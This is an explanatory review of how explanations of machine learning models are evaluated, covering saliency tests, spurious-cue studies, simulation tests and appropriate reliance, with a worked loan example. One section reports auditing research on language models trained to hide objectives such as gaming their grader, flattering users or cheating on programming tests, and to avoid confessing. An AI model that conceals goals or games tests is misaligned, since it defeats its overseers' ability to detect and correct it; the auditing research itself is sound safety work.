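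A failure can also be hard to interpret. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed. However, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the original failure on another network. A developer is best served by running the test on the kind of images and fault that the method will have to deal with.

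### People looking for faults

A faithful explanation still has to help someone find the fault. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from husky dogs. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to classify any animal on snow as a wolf. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME's explanations for the same pictures.

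| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and some students might have worked out the role of snow that way. The fault was also easy to spot because snow is visible and has a name.

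In the same paper, workers from an online marketplace chose between two classifiers that sorted texts into Christian and atheist. The first scored 94.0% on the standard test because it exploited clues such as message headers, but only 57.3% on new web pages. The second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Most workers who saw explanations picked the second, which generalised better despite its lower test score. Other workers deleted words that seemed irrelevant to the subject from the first classifier's vocabulary, spending 3.6 minutes each on average. After three rounds by different people, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the classifier generalised much better. This is the clearest case of explanations helping people to repair a model, and again anyone who could read the words could recognise the fault.

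Later studies were less encouraging. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heat maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some models were sound, while others had learned from mislabelled examples, had lost the weights in their top layer, or relied on the background of the picture.

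Testers firmly rejected the models with mislabelled data or missing weights because the predicted breeds were wrong, and paid little attention to the heat maps. They were less sure about the model that relied on the background. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the type of heat map, and some testers still recommended it. Most of them had noticed that the map did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Explanations should matter most for this fault, because a model that relies on the background can still get the label right. But every tester saw heat maps, so the study cannot show what difference the maps made.

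### Cues that nobody suspects

A spurious cue is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it, like the snow in the husky study, which was visible in the pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the tester does not know what to look for.

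They worked partly with hand X-rays, from which a model estimates the patient's stage of development. They produced a model that relied on a hospital tag by pasting the tag onto every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty only if adding a cue, such as the tag, switched its answer to the class linked with that cue in more than 85% of cases. When they gave the faulty model X-rays with the tag, the heat maps highlighted the tag fairly well, with a similarity to the ideal map of between 0.65 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 means identical. A tester who looks only at X-rays without the tag can't find the fault this way, because a heat map can't highlight something that is not in the picture.

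The heat maps also raised false alarms. On tagged X-rays, they partly highlighted the tag even when the model was sound and ignored it. Their similarity to the map that would have been correct for the faulty model was 0.46 to 0.61. A developer could waste days fixing a model that worked. When the cue was a blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew what they were testing for.

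Adebayo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, again from 1 to 5. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, as a control, only the predictions. The explanations were a heat map (SmoothGrad), a ranking of the most influential training images, or a score from TCAV, a method that measures how much the output depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures. The table gives the median ratings.

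| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for finding a cue the tester does not know about. That may be slightly too strong, because even without a warning, heat maps and TCAV lowered the median for the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the median for the sound one at 4. They made people doubt the faulty model but not reject it. That doubt could be enough to start an investigation, but it would not stop a release.

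*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues. The 2022 figures give this some support. On X-rays without the tag, three of the four heat map methods gave noticeably different maps for the faulty and the sound model, with similarities of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer who has only the faulty model cannot make this comparison, and would not know that the maps looked unusual.

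### Explanations inside companies

Companies that used explanations in this period mostly gave them to their own engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to work out why their models performed badly on certain inputs. The rest described how their organisations used explanations. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually based on Shapley values, which also underlie SHAP. Machine learning engineers were the most common audience, though some loan officers and content moderators also saw attributions. Most organisations in this second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice, so they were probably more interested in the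 subject than most.

The interviewees did not show some explanations to the public because they took too long to compute, could leak private data, or revealed spurious correlations. Organisations also tended to judge whether an explanation was correct by whether domain experts agreed with it, and many tried to bring explanations and expert judgement closer together. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, agreement with an expert measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Disagreement is more informative for an engineer, provided that someone checks the model before anyone adjusts the explanation.

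Engineers can also misread their tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists work with explanation tools and surveyed another 197. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed generalised additive models, readable models that add up a separate contribution from each input, much like the loan model. The task was to find common problems with data and models. The data scientists trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

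*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. The tools' charts apparently gave practitioners such an answer before they had looked properly at the data.

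Experience may offer some protection. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that novices used these tools out of curiosity, while experts were more cautious and more concerned with efficiency. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, found a similar contrast among 20 users of a tool for building models without programming. Novices rated the explanations more favourably, and experts were more critical of their completeness. At least 80% of users completed each task, but the tasks were to generate, interpret and compare explanations, not to find a planted fault.

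### Auditing language models

Developers of large language models face a harder version of the same problem, because a model may have picked up an aim or habit that it does not reveal in conversation. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*) tested whether auditors could uncover one. They trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it in training, then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*).

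The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. The weights allowed them to use interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that tend to correspond to recognisable topics. But no team had the training data without the weights, so the game could not show how much the tools contributed. It also covered only one model and one fault.

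Sheshadri and colleagues addressed the problem of scale by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The auditor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

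With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised success to 58.0% without examining the audited model's internals. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, such as openings of raw text for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped on the easiest group of models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

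One model had a hidden scepticism about laws to regulate AI. On one version of this model, the auditor found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the auditor to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 15 when a helper model wrote opening words for the model's replies. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests. The autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems, but the auditor still asked generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. The people who rated dog classifiers without a warning also had trouble thinking of the right hypothesis.

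The comparison does not settle whether looking inside a model is worthwhile. The helper model wrote new prompts for the best tools, while most of the internal tools analysed the audited model's response to 50 generic prompts. Without the helper, the external tools did no better than chat. All 56 models had a fault and the auditor had ten guesses, so the experiment did not measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a sound model. No human auditors took part, and people might use the same evidence better or worse. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

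### Time to investigate

Developers can make up for some of these weaknesses by taking the time to check explanations. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the hospital tag can remove the tag from a thousand X-rays, compare the outputs, retrain the model and test it again. A false lead wastes some hours of work, but an explanation that is only occasionally right may still be useful if it suggests something to check.

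The loan officer sees only one application and has perhaps a minute to review it. She cannot run the model on altered copies, see how it treats other customers or change its weights. If the attribution table overstates the importance of the debt ratio, she has no practical way to find out before she decides, and the applicant suffers the consequences.

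## Testing whether people understand the model

Before installing the system, the bank can test whether people such as the loan officer understand the attribution table. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts these tests into three levels.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Examples include deletion tests of faithfulness and counting the rules in an explanation to see whether it is short. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. Students might look at loan applications and guess what the model will recommend. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. A bank's loan officers would decide applications with and without the explanation, and the bank would compare their decisions with what borrowers later repaid.

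Each level of testing costs more than the one before. The cheaper tests are worth running only if their results help predict results on the real task, and Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which simplified tasks meet that condition.

### How often researchers test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers that used words related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 of them also contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 (0.7% of the total) actually included one.

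Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) found a much higher share in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, a review of more than 300 papers that introduced an explanation method at major AI conferences. One in five had tested the method with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few selected examples.

The two figures have different denominators. A keyword search also picks up papers that mention interpretability in passing and have no new explanation to test, and it can miss user studies that use unusual terms. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) counted only papers that included people and found 97 in five years of leading conferences, so it gives no share. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, states that many studies never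 involve people but gives no number. One in five is probably the more relevant figure for someone choosing an explanation method.

The seminar report also notes that researchers don't agree on what to measure. In a preliminary review of 160 publications, one participant, Timo Speith, found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable systems.

### Predicting what the model will do

The most common objective tests of understanding are simulation tests. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person either predicts the output after a given change to the input or chooses a change that will produce a different output.

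A new applicant to the bank from the earlier example has average income and job tenure and a debt ratio of 0.45. The baseline is 0.5 and debt contributes −3 × (0.45 − 0.30) = −0.45, so the log-odds are 0.05 and the model narrowly recommends approval. A student who has learned only that high debt leads to refusal will wrongly predict refusal on this forward question. If the debt ratio rises to 0.48, debt contributes −0.54, the total falls to −0.04 and the recommendation changes to refusal. If the student has to choose a debt ratio that changes the recommendation, any value above about 0.467 is correct.

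People can score well on such a test without understanding the model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and an experienced officer who knows nothing about it judges 80% of applications correctly. If their errors are independent, she would predict the model's recommendation in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases just by judging the applications herself. The explanation can also reveal the answer, since anyone who sees the full attribution table can add up the contributions to get the recommendation.

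Hase and Bansal (2020) designed the experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI* to rule out both shortcuts. Trained students predicted the outputs of models that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as high or low. The researchers balanced the cases so that the models were wrong as often as right, so knowing the correct answer did not help. The students made predictions before and after seeing explanations. In the forward test, they studied explained examples and then predicted new cases without explanations. In the counterfactual test, they saw the explanation for the original input and predicted the output for an altered version.

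The experiments compared five kinds of explanation and collected more than 2,000 responses. They found clear evidence of a benefit in only two cases. LIME improved predictions on the income data by about 11 percentage points, and a method based on similar training examples improved counterfactual predictions by almost 10. No method clearly helped on the film reviews.

### Predicting, following and catching errors

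Someone who can predict a model's output may still use the model badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) measured these two abilities separately in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of pre-registered online experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression model, which computes a weighted sum of each apartment's features. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see the weights or only the model's estimate. The models were functionally identical, so differences between the groups came from what participants saw.

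Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates, so the transparent model succeeded on a forward simulation test.

The researchers also measured how closely people's final estimates followed the model's when following it would have helped them. They found no benefit from the simple transparent model, so being able to work out the model's estimate did not make people more willing to use it.

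The third measure used apartments with an odd layout, such as one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's estimate was badly wrong. People who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes than people who saw only the estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights caused information overload, so participants may have paid less attention to the strange apartment. A bank that ran only the first test would have chosen to show the weights, even though they made serious errors harder to catch.

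### How people reason from weights and rules

Test scores do not show how people reach their answers. To find out, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim asked 24 students to think aloud as they predicted a neural network's outputs (*Rules or Weights?*, 2026). The students had either a list of weights, much like the loan model's, or a decision tree, whose branches are if-then rules.

When shown weights, some students did the multiplication and addition roughly, skipping the small terms. Others avoided the arithmetic and judged by which values looked high and whether each feature raised or lowered the output. When shown rules, students followed the tree's branches from the top. When they had to change the output, they worked backwards through one of these procedures, moved a value across a threshold in the tree, or repeated an earlier change.

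In the main study, 340 online participants tried to classify wines or mushrooms the way the model would. The researchers hid the meaning of the labels so that participants couldn't rely on knowing which mushrooms are poisonous. Participants given rules in a decision tree predicted 78.7% of the mushroom outputs correctly when they could see the tree and 63.9% when they had to remember it. For wine, the figures were 74.8% and 63.9%. Guessing would give 50%. For participants given feature weights instead, hiding the weights made no significant difference, apparently because people remember "alcohol counts in favour" more easily than a set of thresholds.

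Neither format was better overall. People did better with rules than with weights on the mushroom data when they could see the explanation (78.7% against 65.6%), but better with weights on the wine data when the explanation was hidden (72.3% against 63.9%). Counterfactual questions, which asked people to change the model's output, were harder. On the wine data, people succeeded in 43.6% of attempts with weights and 26.8% with rules. A designer who tested only one data set or one kind of question could easily recommend the wrong format.

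Bin Rawshan and colleagues also built CoXAM, a computer model of the person taking the test. It assumes that people weigh accuracy against effort when they choose a strategy s:

value(s) = probability of a correct answer − γ × expected time

where γ is how much the person minds spending another second. In one condition, tracing the tree took a simulated user 9.1 seconds and judging by feature directions took 11.1. If γ were 0.01 (an invented figure), the two seconds saved would be worth two percentage points of accuracy. The simulated users did prefer the tree there, although it was slightly less accurate. CoXAM also put about 43% of the counterfactual answers from people with rules down to repeating an earlier change, the least successful strategy.

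These shares are inferences, because the researchers did not directly observe how the 340 participants reasoned. CoXAM's forward accuracies came within about two percentage points of the participants' own, but the researchers had first tuned it to each participant's answers. Another 300 people failed a comprehension check after the tutorial and took no further part, so the accuracy figures leave out many people who had trouble following the explanations.

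A companion study, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim's *CoAX* (2026), did the same for feature attribution. Its 335 participants saw signed attributions like those in the loan table, importance scores without a sign, or no explanation. Apart from those who seemed to guess, everyone who saw signed attributions was best described as adding them up. Hase and Bansal had blocked this shortcut, but *CoAX* allowed it, so a high score with signed attributions mostly shows that people can compare the lengths of bars.

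Importance scores led to more varied reasoning. Depending on the data set, 37–39% of sessions fitted a strategy of working out the sign missing from each score and then adding up the scores, and 18–37% fitted recalling earlier cases that were similar on the important features. In 22–35%, people seemed to ignore the explanation. A few people looked for patterns in the scores, as if a feature's importance were its value. The trials with no explanation in view give better evidence of learning. In those trials, people who had trained with either kind of explanation generally did better than people who had never seen one.

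### Conclusions the explanation does not support

Simulation tests measure how well people understand the model, but people can also misunderstand the explanation itself. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants correctly read what each chart showed. When a chart didn't contain the information needed to answer a question, they rarely noticed, and made up an assumption that let them answer it.

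One participant saw in a feature attribution chart that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that "their values were low and we need to increase them". But a negative contribution doesn't show that a value is low or that increasing it would help. In the loan model, the weight on debt is the same for every applicant, so paying off debt always helps. A neural network might treat very high debt as a bad sign, and very low debt too, because the applicant has hardly any credit history. Its attribution for one applicant would look the same as the loan model's.

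Xuan and colleagues then gave 316 online participants ten questions each about either an attribution chart or a set of ICE curves, which plot how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varies. Six of the ten questions could not be answered from the explanation, and every question offered the option "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had only the explanation and a short note on what it communicates chose this option for 28.7% of the unanswerable questions about attributions and 16.4% of those about ICE curves. They did much better on the answerable questions, with 67.6% correct for attributions. A test with only answerable questions would therefore have missed most of the misunderstanding.

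Two other groups practised with a chatbot beforehand. One version pointed out when the chart could not answer a question and explained why, and the other also supplied a chart that could.

| Unanswerable questions recognised | Attribution | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot states the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot states the limits and adds a suitable chart | 65.7% | 60.6% |

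The chatbot was not available during the test, so people had learned something. Their scores on the answerable questions rose too, so they had not simply become more willing to answer "cannot tell". But the chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, and the test questions closely resembled the misreadings from the interviews that the researchers had used to prepare the chatbot. It is hard to say how well people could apply what they learned to a chart the chatbot had not covered.

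### What questionnaires measure

Many studies ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, how far they trust the system, or how well they feel they understand it. In the papers Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations improved how well people felt they understood the system, but had mixed effects on measured understanding. Stumpf and colleagues recommend collecting both measures because comparing them shows whether people are overconfident.

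The report also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. An officer may distrust the model and still follow it because she has many cases waiting. The report warns that one frequently used trust questionnaire tends to include ideas other than trust.

Earlier questionnaires may have fallen short because they measured satisfaction and trust rather than whether people could predict the system. A more direct question might do better. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, developed a six-item scale with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". They tested it with 200 online workers and a simple program that classified sentences as positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. The program's explanations were faithful because the word scores were its whole method. Participants saw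 20 examples, predicted the output for new sentences and then filled in the scale.

People rated the program as more predictable when the explanation highlighted words than when it used bar charts, but the format had no significant effect on how well they actually predicted it. Adding random noise to the word scores made predictions worse without significantly changing the ratings. The evidence on noise is weaker because only 25 people saw each noisy version.

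Schuff and colleagues nevertheless report that the ratings predict correctness in a statistical model that allows for curved relationships and accounts for trust and other ratings. In the same model, people who trusted the program more predicted it less well. The plain correlation between felt predictability and correctness was close to zero, at 0.05. A team that has only the average rating from a pilot study still can't tell whether its users understand the system.

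### From the proxy task to the decision

Predicting the model is a proxy task for the bank, since its officers' real task is to decide on loans. The argument for using it anyway is roughly that people who can predict a model have a good mental model of it, which includes knowing where it fails. They will then make better decisions, because they will overrule the model where it fails and follow it elsewhere. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan and colleagues take a cautious version of this view, calling understanding the AI's predictions a prerequisite for effective teamwork.

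Someone who can predict a model's outputs may still not know which ones are wrong. A loan officer who has memorised the model's weights can predict every recommendation without recognising any of the mistakes. To recognise a mistake, she needs information about the applicant that the model lacks, such as the fact that a car loan ends next month. She also doesn't need to predict the recommendation, because it is on her screen. In the apartment experiments, too, the people who were best at predicting the model were not the best at catching its errors.

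Understanding the model may not be necessary for better decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system of random highlights that would improve decisions without teaching users anything about the model.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether a proxy task and a real decision task favour the same kind of explanation. Both tasks concerned the fat content of meals shown in photographs. In one online experiment, participants did the proxy task, predicting what the AI would decide. In another, they made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Some explanations gave examples and others gave general rules.

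Results on the proxy task did not predict results on the actual decision. Participants' ratings didn't predict them either, even when given straight after the real task. According to Schuff and colleagues' summary, people could prefer and trust one interface even though they performed worse with it than with the alternative.

The study tested only one decision, made by online participants with little at stake, and compared only a few explanation designs. It shows that a proxy can mislead, so a good score is not proof of better decisions, but not that proxies always mislead. They remain the right test when the goal is prediction, as it is for an auditor who has to anticipate how a system will treat a group of customers.

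Testing the real decision is also difficult because each participant may see only a few model errors. For a study in which doctors correct a tumour classifier, Stumpf and colleagues suggest using 20 images, of which the model gets three wrong, because doctors who see many mistakes soon stop trusting the system. Catching one of those three errors by luck would raise a doctor's detection rate by 33 percentage points, so the study would need many doctors to measure reliably whether an explanation helps them notice when the model is wrong.

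## Appropriate reliance and complementary performance

A bank that tests real decisions has to define good use of the model's advice. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. An officer who follows every recommendation wastes her own knowledge, and one who ignores them all gets nothing from the model. Researchers measure appropriate reliance in several ways, which can produce different results for the same decisions.

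### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and factory controls, which Lee and See reviewed in *Trust in automation* (2004). They too distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. They describe trust as the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trustworthiness is how capable the system really is.

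Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See describe similar failures as misuse and disuse. When the automated navigation of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

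Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared how far people said they relied on an AI with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation noticed more of the automation's failures than the others did (53.4% against 18.7%), so the scale would have misidentified the careless operators.

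Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, but matching its average accuracy is not enough. Suppose the loan model is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones. If three-quarters of applicants are salaried, it is right 80% of the time overall. An officer who expects 80% accuracy for everyone has calibrated trust overall, but she trusts the model too little with salaried applicants and too much with self-employed ones. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity.

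In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. They conclude that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. They also found that researchers still disagree about which behavioural measure to use.

### One hundred loan decisions

An invented set of 100 loan applications illustrates the disagreement. A loan officer first decides each application alone, then sees the AI's recommendation and may change her decision. The right decision is to approve applicants who would repay and refuse those who would not.

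| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer right at first** | 62 | 13 |
| **Officer wrong at first** | 18 | 7 |

The AI alone would get 80 of the 100 decisions right and the officer alone 75. They disagree about 31 applications. If she chose the correct answer each time they disagreed, she would get 93 decisions right. She can't get the other seven right by choosing between the two answers, because both are wrong.

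The bank runs the test once without explanations and once with them. The table assumes that the officer never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her.

| What happens | Without explanations | With explanations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 62 | 62 | Right |
| Only the AI right, officer switches | 12 | 16 | Right |
| Only the AI right, officer doesn't switch | 6 | 2 | Wrong (underreliance) |
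| Only the officer right, she doesn't switch | 9 | 5 | Right |
| Only the officer right, she switches | 4 | 8 | Wrong (overreliance) |
| Both wrong | 7 | 7 | Wrong |

The team scores 83 with and without explanations. This is complementary performance, because it beats both the officer's 75 and the AI's 80. The explanations prevented four errors of underreliance but caused four of overreliance, so their effects cancel out in the average accuracy.

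Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios that make this change visible:

relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals to switch ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Without explanations, the officer's ratios are 12/18 = 0.67 and 9/13 = 0.69. With explanations, they are 16/18 = 0.89 and 5/13 = 0.38. She now accepts more of the good advice she needs, but also follows most of the bad advice she could have resisted.

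Agreement rates do not measure whether reliance is appropriate. The officer's final decision matches the AI's recommendation in 85 cases without explanations and 93 with them. A company that wants its staff to accept the model might report this as a success, although accuracy has not changed. An agreement rate of 85% is also compatible with very different scores. The officer sides with the AI in 16 disagreements. If the AI were right in all 16, she would score 91, and if it were wrong in 13 of them, she would score 65.

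Both ratios leave out the 69 cases in which the officer and the AI agree from the start. An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, includes them. On that view, the officer's rejection rate without explanations is only 7.5% (6 of 80 correct recommendations). But she had already reached the same answer in 62 of the 80 cases, so those 62 don't show whether she can recognise good advice. In the other 18, she needed the AI's help and rejected it a third of the time.

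The traditional view also counts the seven shared errors as overreliance, though the officer would have made them anyway. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review use this view, and another ten use the two ratios. The remaining two assess whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Under their definition, the seven errors are "detrimental reliance". So two papers can report different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour.

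How much a team can gain depends on whether the person and the AI make different errors. In the table, their individual scores stay at 80 and 75, and only the overlap in their errors changes.

| Overlap between errors | Only the officer right | Both wrong | Score with perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer also makes every error the AI makes | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Errors are independent | 15 | 5 | 95 |
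| They never make the same error | 20 | 0 | 100 |

The officer can improve on the AI only in cases that she gets right and it gets wrong. If there are no such cases, no explanation can help her beat the AI by choosing between their answers. A bank that wants complementary performance should therefore check how her errors and the AI's overlap before it spends money on explanations.

### The two ratios in experiments

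Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from an AI classifier. Half the participants also saw words highlighted according to their LIME scores. The classifier was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time.

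| | Advice only | Advice and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switches to the AI | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Correct refusals to switch | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The increase in correct switches was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in correct refusals was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues infer that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often, since that would also have reduced correct refusals. The experiment was too small to support this firmly, because its margin of error allows for a fall in correct refusals of about 10 percentage points, as large as the rise in correct switches. Neither group achieved complementary performance.

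*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that the ratios moved in opposite directions, as in the loan example. When explanations included examples, correct switches were 0.3–32.9% higher than with feature attribution alone, while correct refusals were 1.0–24.6% lower than with no explanation. These ranges are wide and the two comparisons use different reference groups, so they don't show how much one kind of error increases as the other decreases.

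A single score for appropriate reliance can hide this trade. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations in ordinary language, first with one overall recommendation and then with advice broken down by type of data. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points in the first case and 3.8 in the second. But people overruled wrong advice slightly less often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations affected people's willingness to follow advice about as much when it was wrong as when it was right, and the paper warns against concluding that people became better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, following it a little more often will raise the overall score even if a person's judgement has not improved.

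### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

An officer can use advice poorly by following it too often, too rarely, or about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate how much each fault worsens her decisions. They treat the officer's first decision and the AI's recommendation as two pieces of advice and measure how well she chooses between them.

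The calculation starts with two reference scores. The baseline R₀ is the score from always following the adviser that is better on average, which is 80 in the loan example. The benchmark R is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the application and both recommendations, and always follows the adviser more likely to be right. If the application always contains enough information to tell which adviser is right, R is 93. The difference of 13 is the most that combining the two advisers can add.

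Next comes the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI. The ideal decision-maker would do so in 18 of 31 cases, or 58%. The officer does so in 16 without explanations (52%) and 24 with them (77%), so by this definition she slightly underrelies at first and then overrelies. Guo and colleagues work out the best score possible at the person's actual reliance level, Rᵐ, and compare it with the score B that the person achieved:

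reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

With 16 acceptances, the officer's best possible score would be 91, which she would get by accepting only correct recommendations and missing two of the 18. With 24 acceptances, her best possible score would be 87, because she would have to accept six wrong recommendations along with all 18 correct ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
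|---|---|---|
| Best score at her reliance level | 91 | 87 |
| Actual score | 83 | 83 |
| Reliance loss | 2 loans (15% of the possible gain) | 6 loans (46%) |
| Discrimination loss | 8 loans (62%) | 4 loans (31%) |

The total loss is ten loans with or without explanations, but the remedies differ. Without explanations, the officer mainly needs help telling which recommendations are wrong. The larger problem when she sees explanations is that she accepts too many recommendations.

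The explanations made the officer readier to accept advice but no better at judging it, even though her discrimination loss fell. Someone who accepts nearly everything has fewer opportunities to choose badly, so the loss can fall without any improvement in judgement. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. Its measure d′ converts the officer's acceptance rates for right and wrong advice into positions on a normal curve and takes the distance between them. The rates are 0.67 and 0.31 without explanations, and 0.89 and 0.62 with them. In both cases d′ is 0.93.

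Guo and colleagues applied their method to earlier experiments. In one by Bansal and colleagues, people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Accepting its advice on the wrong questions lowered it far more. In a study by Lai and Tan of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have improved on it. The experiment therefore could not show much about whether explanations help people and AI complement each other.

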